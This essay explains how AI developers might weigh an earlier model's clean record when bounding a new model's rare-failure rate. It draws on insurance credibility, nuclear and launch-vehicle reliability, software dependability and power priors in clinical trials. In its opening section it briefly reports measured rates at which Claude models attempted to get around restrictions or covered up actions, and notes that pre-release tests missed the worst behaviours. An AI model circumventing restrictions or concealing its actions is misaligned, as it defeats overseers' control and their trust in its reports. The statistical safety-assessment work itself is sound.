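# Weighing evidence from earlier AI models when estimating the risk of a new one

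## Why the old model's record matters and how much depends on its weight

Statisticians call it borrowing when they use data about one thing to help estimate a property of a related thing. A drug company with a small trial may borrow from an earlier trial of the same drug. An engineer certifying a new pump may borrow from the service history (called heritage data) of an older pump of similar design. Companies that build AI models can do the same. When a new version of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents) is ready for release, the version it replaces has often handled millions of conversations. The company has a fair idea of how often the older version did something it should not have done, but knows far less about the new one.

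The numbers from here on come from a simple example. Model A, the old version, has completed 1,000,000 sessions without a failure, and Model B, its successor, has completed 3,000 without a failure. A session is one independent opportunity for the unwanted behaviour, such as one conversation or one agent task. A failure is one occurrence of that behaviour, and the failure rate is the probability that a session contains one. The developer wants a figure that B's failure rate very probably does not exceed. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but ignoring A gives a figure of about 1 in 1,000, while treating A and B as the same model gives about 3 in a million.

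### Why the new record is short

Testing time before a release is scarce. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says outside evaluators get "days rather than weeks". Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers also test in a hurry. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. In the model's system card (the developer's account of its tests), published in April 2026, the company acknowledged that the tests in this window missed the most concerning behaviours, which surfaced only in later monitored use. One reason it gave was that many of the worst behaviours are rare, so testers need many transcripts to spot them.

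A model's record grows quickly once the model is public, but by then the developer has already decided to release it, and the next version is close. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is dated 9 June, its system card for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Every ten to twelve weeks, then, the developer must decide whether to release a model that has little record of its own.

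A short record matters more when the failures of interest are rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion sessions a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures daily, but a test of 3,000 sessions has only a 0.3% chance of finding at least one. Rates this low do occur in practice. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from Mythos Preview and its earlier versions, and clear cover-ups by the earlier versions in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic reported the same 0.01% ceiling for attempted circumvention by Claude Opus 5. Completions and transcripts are different units from sessions, but 0.01%, or 1 in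 10,000, is a sensible failure rate for examining what a developer can claim.

OpenAI has found a fairly cheap way to run more tests on a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes cutting off real conversations with the old model before a reply and letting the new model write that reply. This gives the new model a much longer record, though it usually covers one reply at a time, and long agent tasks with live tools are much harder to replay. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest failure rate the method can measure at about 1 in 200,000 messages in the company's experiments. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

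### From a clean record to an upper bound

If each session fails with probability p (the failure rate), independently of the others, the record follows a Bernoulli model, like repeated tosses of a biased coin. The probability of a particular sequence with k failures in n sessions is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). For a clean record, k is zero and the probability is (1 − p)^n. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, use this expression for safety-critical systems, and Williams and colleagues treat each sampled reply as a Bernoulli trial.

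The statistical model is a simplification. Sessions that start from the same few prompts tend to fail together, so 3,000 of them may provide only as much information as far fewer independent sessions. Also, p is an average over everything users ask. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to elicit the behaviour. The failure rate can therefore change when the mix of requests changes, even if the AI model stays the same.

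Many people would reach first for the textbook error bar, which takes the observed rate and adds about two standard errors on either side. The standard error is the square root of (observed rate) × (1 − observed rate) / n. With no failures the observed rate is zero, so the error bar has zero width, and 20 clean sessions seem to prove perfection as firmly as 20 million. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, document this collapse on small language model benchmarks. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the error bar when samples are large.)

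A better approach is to ask how high p could be before a clean record became implausible. Set the probability of the clean record to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of n sessions would happen less than one time in twenty. Doctors have long used this shortcut for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and credit it to Hanley. For B's 3,000 sessions, the shortcut gives a p of about 1 in 1,000.

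The Bayesian method gives almost the same number and can also include old evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability distribution for p before the new data, and ends with a posterior, the distribution after the new data. A convenient prior here is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Multiplying this density by the Bernoulli probability of the data adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Beta distribution, with the k new failures added to a and the n − k clean sessions added to b.

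With a = b = 1 the prior is flat, so every failure rate p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After n clean sessions the posterior density is (n + 1) × (1 − p)^n, and the probability that p is above some value u is (1 − u)^(n + 1). Setting this probability to 5% gives u ≈ 3/(n + 1). This is the 95% upper bound, meaning the true failure rate is below it with 95% posterior probability.

The choice of starting prior matters a little, but far less than the treatment of A's record, which can move the bound by a factor of more than 300. Williams and colleagues smooth their counts with a = b = 1/2, which assumes half as much prior evidence. For B alone, that choice would lower the bound from 10 to about 6.4 in 10,000.

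### What each old session is worth

Suppose each of A's sessions counts as a fraction a0, the discount weight, of one of B's. The developer ignores A's record if a0 = 0 and assumes one failure rate for both versions if a0 = 1, which statisticians call complete pooling. In between, A's million clean sessions are worth a0 × 1,000,000 clean sessions of B, a number called the effective sample size. The power prior is a statistical method that formalizes this discounting.

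*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers the "borrowing" of data from earlier trials, among other methods. Under the draft, companies would express the influence of borrowed data in the same unit, effective sample size, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*.

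With a flat prior, the running example comes out as follows.

| Discount weight (a0) | Effective sample size of A's record | Total with B's 3,000 | 95% upper bound for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 10 in 10,000 (1 in 1,000) |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 7.5 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 2.3 in 10,000 |
| 0.027 | 27,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 103,000 | 0.29 in 10,000 |
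| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,003,000 | 0.03 in 10,000 (3 in a million) |

Suppose the developer wants to claim that B fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 30,000 clean sessions. B has 3,000, so A's record must count for the other 27,000, which requires a weight of at least 0.027 (27,000/1,000,000). With the a = b = 1/2 prior, the threshold would be about 0.016.

Even if 37 of A's sessions count as only one of B's, A's record is so long that it supplies nine-tenths of the evidence for the claim about B. The alternative is to test B for another 27,000 sessions, so the weight has to be reliable enough to justify skipping those tests.

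### Two ways to be wrong

If B's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that its 3,000 sessions will contain no failures, giving an observed rate of zero. One failure would give an observed rate of 1 in 3,000, more than three times too high, and no rate between these two is possible. Using A's record can reduce this scatter from sample to sample, which statisticians call variance. If A shared B's rate, the pooled record would contain about 100 failures, and the estimate would usually be within 10 or 20% of the true rate.

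An earlier model's record is worth using, because there is some evidence that it helps predict how a new model will behave. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a naive forecast that every type of misbehaviour would stay exactly as common as it was in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, the simulation came closer than the naive forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score across all 20 was no better.

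Pooling brings a different error, bias, which is a systematic shift towards the wrong answer. Write m for the effective sample size of A's record and n for the number of B's sessions. On average, the weighted estimate equals

(m × A's rate + n × B's rate) / (m + n)

The estimate therefore differs from B's true rate by a fraction m/(m + n) of the difference between the two versions' rates. That fraction is 90% at the threshold weight of 0.027 and 99.7% at complete pooling, where the estimate reflects almost none of the change from A to B.

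Suppose B is much worse than A and fails in 5 of every 10,000 sessions. It still has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 sessions without a failure. If it does, the developer who pools completely would announce a bound of 3 in a million, about 170 times below the true rate. The developer who gives A's record a weight of 0.027 would announce a bound five times too low. The bound from B's sessions alone, 1 in 1,000, would still be above the true rate.

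Failure rates change from one model to the next, some much more than others. In the production traffic that Williams and colleagues measured, hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, then 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. Disallowed content about self-harm changed much less, with rates of 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7. Giving the old model's rate a heavy weight would therefore have predicted the new model's rate well for self-harm but badly for hateful content. Not all of this change came from switching models, since the rate in the median category varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next.

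A developer may change the training data and the reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good results) between versions, and the more capable new model gets harder jobs with less supervision. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models, because of its capabilities and the new uses people found for it.

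### Where could the weight come from?

B's own clean record is little help in choosing a0. The probability of 3,000 clean sessions is 99.7% if B fails once in a million sessions, and still 74% if it fails a hundred times as often. The data favour the lower failure rate by a factor of only 1.35, so a developer who doubted before the test that B was as safe as A has nearly as much reason to doubt it afterwards.

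Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions, which in effect sets a0 to zero after any change. Salako and colleagues accept that small changes can drastically reduce reliability, but they say this is rare and that one might reasonably find the rule too harsh. They write that the old evidence is "still relevant, but a little less so", and that the hard part is quantifying how much less. AI developers already appeal to earlier models in prose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with prior models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely.

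"A little less" could mean 0.9 or 0.5, both far above the 0.027 threshold. It could also mean 0.001, in which case A's million sessions would add only as much evidence as one extra afternoon of testing. The central question is where a developer could get a value for a0, and whether any value is defensible when nobody knows how much the failure rate changed between A and B.

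## Heritage data in insurance and reliability engineering, 1960s to 1990s

Insurance companies have long had to weigh a short record against a long one. An insurer has only a few years of claims from a new customer but many years of claims from other customers of the same class. Charging everyone the class average would be unfair to careful drivers, and charging each driver only by their own record would make the price jump after every accident. By the 1960s, American actuaries were using a compromise:

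price = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average

They called Z the credibility of the customer's own record. It ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the record gets longer. Z is the weight on the new evidence, whereas the discount weight a0 applies to the old evidence. *Experience Rating and Credibility* (Buhlmann, 1965) reported that the formula had done "an excellent job" in the American market. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a textbook chapter, says that several insurance laws require actuaries to use credibility.

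### The credibility formula

The formula began as a practical device, and Bühlmann gave a short derivation. Each customer has a true average claim, μ, which differs between customers, and each year's claims scatter around it. After n years, the customer's observed average is x. The actuary chooses a and b to minimize the average squared error of a + b × x as an estimate of μ.

The error a + b × x − μ is the sum of two parts. One is b × (x − μ), which comes from luck in the n years observed. The other is a − (1 − b) × μ, which comes from relying on a fixed number instead of the customer's record. The parts are uncorrelated, so their average squares simply add up. The best choice of a is (1 − b) × the class average, and the average squared error is then

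b² × W/n + (1 − b)² × T

Here W is the variance within groups (the scatter of one customer's claims from year to year) and T is the variance between groups (how much the customers' true averages differ). The value of b that makes this smallest is the credibility:

Z = n/(n + k), where k = W/T

The derivation needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution.

For AI models, a version corresponds to a customer and a session to a year. Suppose that versions fail in 1 of every 10,000 sessions on average, and that their failure rates have a standard deviation of 1 in 10,000. A session that fails with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which is almost exactly p when p is small, so W is about 0.0001. T is 0.0001 squared, and k, which is W/T, is about 10,000. B's 3,000 clean sessions get a weight of 3,000/(3,000 + 10,000), or 0.23, and the estimate for B is 0.77 in 10,000.

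The other 0.77 of the weight goes to the average of all versions, not to A's record. A's million sessions measure A's own rate very well, but the developer cannot tell from one version how much versions differ, and so has to get both the average and the spread from another source.

In this example, knowing the average and the spread counts for as much as k = 10,000 sessions, the same as A's record at a discount weight of 0.01. The formula gives only an estimate, but an upper bound follows if the versions' rates have an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are equal. B's 95% upper bound is then 2.3 in 10,000, which is too high for the developer to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

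The weight given to B's own record depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation between versions. If that standard deviation were three times larger, k would be about 1,100 and the weight would be 0.73. If it were three times smaller, k would be 90,000 and the weight would be 0.03. Buhlmann said that estimating W and T directly from data would be of great interest, but that this problem "has not yet been attacked".

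Insurers could tolerate that uncertainty better than a safety engineer can. Buhlmann justified this kind of estimate partly by a balance condition, under which customers with the same claims record should together pay for their own claims. An insurer can undercharge some of these customers and overcharge others as long as the total is right. A developer releasing B is assessing only one version and cannot offset a bad estimate for B with a good one for another model.

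Buhlmann also separated two assumptions that actuaries had tended to make together: that all customers in a class are alike, and that each customer stays the same over time. Nearly all the actuarial work he knew of had dropped only the first. In one paper at the 1965 meeting, Fritz Bichsel let each customer's risk change at random, and Buhlmann suggested studying trends as well. A developer who treats A and B as one product at two dates has to assume that its risk stays constant, and a new version puts that assumption in doubt.

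### One nuclear plant among many

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem, because many important failures are rare at any one plant. Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980), in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, used published general failure rates as a prior and updated them with one plant's own data. Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, applied Bayes' theorem twice. The first stage uses records from many plants to estimate the distribution of failure rates across plants. The second stage takes that distribution as the prior for the plant of interest and updates it with the plant's own record.

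Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, use 23 records of how often nuclear plants lost offsite power, their outside electricity supply. The records contain 29 events in about 332 years of operation. One has no events in 26 years, and another has five in 21.5 years. Kelly and Atwood fit a gamma distribution to the underlying rates, a standard choice for failure rates because its two parameters act like a number of events and a length of observation, here 2.1 events in 23 years. The mean is 0.09 events a year, and 90% of the distribution lies between 0.02 and 0.2.

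A plant with x events in t years then has an estimated rate of

(2.1 + x)/(23 + t)

The plant with no events in 26 years gets an estimate of 0.04 events a year instead of zero. The plant with five events gets 0.16, although its record alone would give 0.23. Both estimates follow the same credibility formula as before, with k equal to 23 years.

For a new plant outside the group, 332 years of other plants' experience count for about as much as 23 years of its own. This discount weight of roughly 0.07 comes from the observed differences between plants rather than from anyone's judgement. The weight is uncertain, though, because the 23 records are also compatible with almost no real difference between plants, in which case the other plants' years should count for much more.

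A developer with few earlier versions is in a worse position. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, reviewed the method for ZEDB, a German database of nuclear plant reliability. They show that with only about ten plants, the analyst's starting assumption about how plants differ keeps influencing the result, however long each plant runs. They also report that different reasonable limits on the gamma distribution's parameters can change the median and the 95% point by a factor of up to five. They discuss a simpler method, published by Vaurio in 1987, which sets the prior by matching the mean and variance of the plants' records. It does not work if there are only two plants or if no plant has had a failure, so it would not work for A and B, which are two versions with no failures.

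The assumed shape of the distribution can also affect the estimate. Kelly and Atwood reanalysed data on digital control equipment whose failure rates varied enormously between sources. The mean rate was 0.09 with a gamma distribution and 1.1 with a lognormal one (in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve). The 95th percentiles were much closer, at 0.43 and 0.55, so the choice of distribution may matter less to a developer who wants an upper bound rather than an average.

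### New rockets and mature ones

Cross and Vesely (2018) report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed significantly more often on early flights than risk assessments predicted. The assessments typically described a mature vehicle, in which testing and flight experience had already removed many of the causes of early failure.

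Cross and Vesely's remedy was to estimate a new vehicle's risk from the early flights of earlier vehicles. In one count, developers with at least five previous successful launches had 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new vehicles, or about 10%.

In *Bayesian Reliability Estimation of a New Expendable Launch Vehicle*, Hong and Kim also start from earlier launches and take the developer's experience into account. They set their prior from the upper end of a 60% confidence interval for the failure probability, which makes the prior somewhat pessimistic.

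The same bias could affect A's record. If A's developer spent months fixing problems that users found, most of the million clean sessions may have come after the fixes. B's first weeks might then resemble A's first weeks more than its last ones. The developer could check this if it kept the dates of A's failures, but not from the total number of clean sessions alone.

### The knowledge factor in car electronics

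Suppliers of car electronics often have to prove reliability with a small test in which no unit may fail. *Efficient Reliability Demonstration using the Probability of Test Success and Bayes Theorem* (Grundler, Dazer and Bertsche, 2022) points out that new products usually share components or concepts with old ones. Engineers can therefore draw on field data, prototype tests or tests of the previous product. The paper describes several methods for doing so, including one by Kleyner and colleagues.

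In 1997, Kleyner and colleagues proposed a prior with a "knowledge factor", usually written ρ, which runs from 0 for an entirely new product to 1 for one that the old record fully describes. If R is the probability that a unit survives the test, the prior for R is

ρ × (distribution from the old product's record) + (1 − ρ) × (flat distribution)

A knowledge factor of 0.5 means there is a 50% chance that the old record applies in full and a 50% chance that it should be ignored. This differs from a discount weight of 0.5, which counts every old test as half a test.

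Suppose a supplier must show that R is at least 90%, with 90% posterior probability. From a flat prior, the supplier must test 21 units without a failure. If the old product passed a test of 20 units without a failure, the new product needs 13 failure-free units with a knowledge factor of 0.2, and only 8 with a factor of 0.5. If the old record were certain to apply, one would be enough.

The test also changes how much the old record counts. If the factor starts at 0.5, eight clean units raise the probability that the old record applies to 0.87, while two failures among the eight lower it to 0.33. This adjustment protects the supplier when the new product does badly. But a clean test increases trust in the old record even when it is too short to detect a modest rise in the failure rate. Later work uses similar mixtures for related problems, and *Mixture priors for Bayesian performance monitoring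 2* (Atwood and Youngblood, 2005) recommends them when performance may have changed recently.

Engineers set the knowledge factor by judging how similar the two products are. Published checks of these judgements against later field failures are hard to find, and a proper check would need data on many products. If engineers give many new products a factor of 0.8, the old record should apply to about 80% of them, so a single product cannot show whether the factor was right.

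Grundler and colleagues suggest a cautious rule for cases where a supplier states a reliability figure but not how many units it tested. The rule is to assume the number of units that, if all were tested without failure, would give 50% confidence in the figure. For a stated reliability of 99%, this is 69 units. Taking the figure at face value would amount to assuming an infinitely large test. The rule compensates for the missing sample size, but it doesn't account for how much the new product differs from the old one.

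### The case against relying on earlier software

Software engineers had particular reasons to distrust old records. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what anyone could show about systems that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls with a required rate below one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They began with the best possible test result, a run with no failures. For someone with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t0 clean hours is

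t0/(t0 + t)

When t equals t0, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, B's 3,000 clean sessions give it an even chance of getting through the next 3,000. An engineer would need to watch a system run for a billion hours without failing before giving it even odds of surviving another billion.

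A strong prior could make up for the lack of test evidence, but nearly all the confidence would then come from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim even odds that it will survive a million. To justify that claim, the engineer must more or less believe, before the test starts, that the system can run that long.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered whether earlier products could justify such a belief. An engineer can misjudge the earlier products because their records are limited, and can also wrongly group the new product with them. They wrote that there was no convincing measure of similarity for software. They asked, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building electronic flight controls, and if so, how similar.

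They also showed how little a run of good products proves. Suppose a development method has produced n products, all of which met the requirement. Starting from no prior knowledge, the probability that the next one will meet it too is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After one success this is two-thirds, and after ten it is 92%. This calculation assumes the engineer knows for certain that the earlier products met the requirement. A longer record for A would make A's success more certain, but A would still count as only one success.

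Engineers can build trust in a mechanical product by improving one weak part at a time. This works less well for software because a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. They cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, quantified the evidence that earlier products provide about a new one. Their model, like the two-stage nuclear method, treats the failure rates of similar products as draws from one unknown distribution. They supposed that three earlier products had each handled 10 million demands (requests to act) without a failure, and asked how likely a new product was to do the same.

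| Evidence | Chance that the new product survives its next 10 million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Three earlier products, 10 million clean demands each | 75% |
| The new product's own 10 million clean demands | 96% |
| Both | 99% |

These figures come from one of several priors Littlewood and Wright tried. The 75% barely changed across their broad priors, but much narrower priors produced very different results. They conclude that earlier products can raise confidence only modestly. That seems a little harsh for a rise from 6% to 75%, though the new product's own record is clearly worth more than those of three predecessors. Adding the predecessors to that record cuts the chance of failure from 4% to 1%, which is useful evidence if it takes almost no effort to collect.

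How well these arguments apply to AI models also depends on the target failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini were mostly concerned with rates near one in a billion, which are too low for any practical test to verify, but a developer can test a claim of 1 in 10,000 directly with about 30,000 sessions without a failure. British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

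### The IEC 61508 rule and its critics

The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, so it avoids the problem of choosing a weight. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard still recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at its highest safety level, while stating that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

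The rule is statistically sound because the 3/n bound assumes that all sessions have the same failure rate. After a change to the system or its use, the old and new sessions no longer come from the same random process, so the engineer cannot simply add the two records together. A strict rule also removes the temptation to call two products similar because a deadline is close.

Salako and colleagues argue that the old record is still relevant, but they agree that this simple addition is no longer valid after a change. They find the loss of evidence most disturbing for systems that need extremely low failure rates, because direct tests of those systems are almost never long enough. They add that some changes, such as removing a known defect or adding an independent safety monitor, give engineers good reason to expect improvement. They later turn such expectations into formal claims.

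The critics have the stronger argument about relevance. In the nuclear example, no two plants were identical, yet the other plants' records still improved the estimate for each one. This was possible because there were 23 plants, enough to give some idea of how much they differed. If a developer has only A, it has no such group to help it decide how much weight to give A's record.

The rule's requirement of identical conditions is also awkward for AI models, because users keep finding new uses for them. Under a strict reading, A's million sessions would no longer count as evidence even about A once people started giving A different kinds of work.

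## Discounting one earlier record with power priors, from 1976

Medical researchers often have just one earlier trial to draw on, much as a developer may have only model A. A drug trial usually compares patients on the new drug with a control group, who get a standard treatment or a placebo. If an earlier trial used the same standard treatment, the patients who got it can serve as extra controls, known as historical controls, and the new trial needs fewer of its own. But the earlier patients' health or care may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

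In *The Combination of Randomized and Historical Controls in Clinical Trials* (1976), the British statistician Stuart Pocock accounted for this danger in the calculation. If θ is the true result for the new controls, Pocock took the true result for the old ones to be θ + δ, where the bias δ is a random number with an average of zero. The old trial's estimate of θ can then be wrong because of chance in which patients were included and because of the bias. Adding more old patients reduces only the error from chance. Pocock also wanted the two trials to match in several ways, including the standard treatment, the rules for admitting patients and the way of judging results.

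The bias can be large even between groups that look alike. Diehl and Perry (1986), in *A comparison of randomized concurrent control groups with matched historical control groups*, matched 43 control groups from cancer trials with historical groups that had the same disease, stage and length of follow-up. Survival or relapse-free survival differed by more than 10 percentage points in 42% of the pairs and by more than 20 points in 21%. Chance explains some of these differences, since trial groups can be small. But if the bias followed a bell curve that put 42% of differences beyond 10 points, only about 11% would be beyond 20, about half the share observed.

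### The power prior

The standard way to discount one old data set came later, from Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*. It uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity. Ibrahim and Chen raise the likelihood of the old data to a power a0 between 0 and 1:

prior for the new study ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a0 × (starting prior)

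For failure counts, this has a simple effect. If A had k0 failures in n0 sessions, its likelihood is p^k0 × (1 − p)^(n0 − k0). Raising it to the power a0 multiplies both exponents by a0, so every old failure and every old clean session counts as a fraction a0 of a new one. With a Beta(a, b) starting prior and k failures in B's n sessions, the posterior for B's failure rate is

Beta(a + a0 × k0 + k, b + a0 × (n0 − k0) + n − k)

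With no failures in either record, this gives the upper bounds already worked out for A and B. If A's million sessions had included 5 failures, a weight of 0.027 would add 0.135 of a failure and about 27,000 clean sessions to B's record. B's 95% upper bound would then be about 1.1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

The discount reduces the counts of failures and clean sessions by the same proportion, so A's observed failure rate stays the same but confidence in it falls. A developer can therefore use a power prior to express doubt about how relevant A's record is to B, but not a suspicion that B is worse. A developer with that suspicion has to widen the prior and also shift it towards higher failure rates.

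### The best weight for a bias of known size

Suppose the developer knows roughly how far apart the two versions' rates are, but not which one is higher. (If the direction were known too, the developer could simply correct A's rate.) Let the old estimate have variance v0 and bias δ, and let the new estimate have variance v1 and no bias. The combined estimate is

w × old estimate + (1 − w) × new estimate

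The share w is not the same as a0, because it also depends on how much new data there is. The bias of the combined estimate is w × δ. Its variance is w² × v0 + (1 − w)² × v1, because the two records are independent. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, is therefore

w² × (v0 + δ²) + (1 − w)² × v1

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w × (v0 + δ²) = (1 − w) × v1, and so

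w = v1/(v0 + v1 + δ²)

Suppose the failure is fairly common, such as refusing a harmless request. The old version did this in 2% of 100,000 sessions, the new version has had 1,000 sessions, and the developer thinks the true rates differ by about half a percentage point. The new estimate has a standard error of 0.44 points, and the old estimate's is a tenth of that. The formula gives the old estimate a share of 0.44, which lowers the typical error from 0.44 to 0.33 points. The 100,000 old sessions count as only about 780 new ones, which is a discount weight of 0.008.

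If the developer keeps that share but has misjudged the bias, borrowing still helps as long as the true difference is below about 0.84 points. Above that, the new version's sessions alone would have given a better estimate. Mean squared error also counts underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally. A developer making a safety claim should worry more about underestimates, so it has reason to give the old record a smaller share than the formula does.

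### From a random change to a discount weight

Usually nobody knows the size of the bias either. Pocock's random bias can then stand in for it, with an average of zero and a variance of s². As an estimate of the new version's rate, the old estimate has a total variance of v0 + s². For bell-shaped data, raising the likelihood to the power a0 turns a variance of v0 into v0/a0. The power prior therefore matches the random bias if v0/a0 = v0 + s², which means

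a0 = v0/(v0 + s²)

With this weight, the power prior gives the old estimate a share of v1/(v0 + v1 + s²), which is the earlier formula with s² in place of δ².

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, established this kind of link formally. Their hierarchical models work like the two-stage nuclear method, with studies in place of plants. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, extended the link to cases where the weight is itself uncertain. They write the matching weight in terms of each study's variance around a common mean. The old and new studies both vary around that mean, so the variance of the difference between them, s², is twice as large.

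Anyone who chooses a discount weight a0 has therefore implicitly chosen a value for s. The value of s is easier to discuss, because it describes how much models change rather than how a statistician should treat a data set.

### Why more old data stops helping

For rare failures, it makes sense to measure changes as ratios, so let s be the standard deviation of the change in the natural log of the failure rate from one version to the next. With s = 1, a typical change multiplies or divides the rate by 2.7, and 95% of changes are within a factor of about 7 in either direction.

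The number of failures in a long record varies by about the square root of k0, so the relative error in the rate is about 1/√k0. The variance of the log rate, v0, is then about 1/k0, which gives

a0 = 1/(1 + k0 × s²)

effective sample size = n0/(1 + k0 × s²)

With s = 1, a record of 5 failures in 1,000,000 sessions is worth 1,000,000/6, or about 167,000 sessions of the new version. A record ten times as long with the same failure rate, 50 failures in 10,000,000 sessions, is worth 10,000,000/51, or about 196,000, so the extra nine million sessions add only about 29,000.

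| s | 95% of changes are within a factor of | Value of 5 failures in 1,000,000 | Value of 50 failures in 10,000,000 | Limit for any record with this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 444,000 sessions | 741,000 sessions | 800,000 sessions |
| 1 | 7 | 167,000 sessions | 196,000 sessions | 200,000 sessions |
| 2 | 50 | 48,000 sessions | 50,000 sessions | 50,000 sessions |

The limit is 1/(failure rate × s²), the number of sessions in which A would be expected to produce 1/s² failures. With s = 1, an old record can never be worth more than the number of sessions expected to produce one failure. When a record's worth is near the limit, the developer knows A's rate almost exactly, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how much B differs from A.

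The same limit applies in medicine. If about 50% of controls survive and the true survival rates in different trials differ by about 10 percentage points, no number of historical controls provides more information than 25 new patients.

B's upper bound also levels off. With s = 1, bell curves for both A's log rate and the change, and B's 3,000 clean sessions included, the tenfold longer record lowers the bound only from about 0.3 to about 0.25 in 10,000. To bring the upper bound below that, a developer has to test B further or find evidence that s is smaller.

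The approximation needs some failures in the old record, preferably more than a handful. If there are none, the log of the observed rate is undefined and 1/k0 is infinite. The formula then gives a0 = 1 for every value of s, which would mean pooling A and B completely even if failure rates often changed a hundredfold between versions. The approximation therefore cannot be used for the running example, in which A has no failures.

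The developer can avoid the approximation by starting with a full distribution for A's failure rate and multiplying that rate by a random factor. With a flat prior for A's rate, a million clean sessions and s = 1, B's 95% upper bound is about 6 in a million, twice the bound from complete pooling. But a clean record shows that A's rate is low without showing how low, so this result depends on the prior for A as well as on s.

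### Letting the data choose the weight

Ibrahim and Chen also proposed giving a0 its own prior and letting the new data update it. They suggested a Beta distribution, which the analyst would set by choosing its mean and standard deviation.

They tried this on two trials of the AIDS drug zidovudine. The old trial had 823 patients. The new one had 183, all with inherited blood-clotting disorders. The outcome was death or progression to AIDS or a related condition. When the prior for a0, the old trial's weight, had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the average weight after seeing the data was 0.02, so the 823 old patients counted as about 16. The 95% interval for the drug's effect ran from −0.82 to 0.57 on a log-odds scale, where negative numbers favour the drug. The interval excluded zero only when the prior mean was 0.99. It then ran from −0.72 to −0.01, and the average weight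 was 0.53.

Ibrahim and Chen were reassured that moderate changes to the prior made little difference to the intervals. But across the whole range they tried, whether the interval excluded zero depended on the prior. They recommended repeating the analysis with both small and large weights rather than relying on a single choice.

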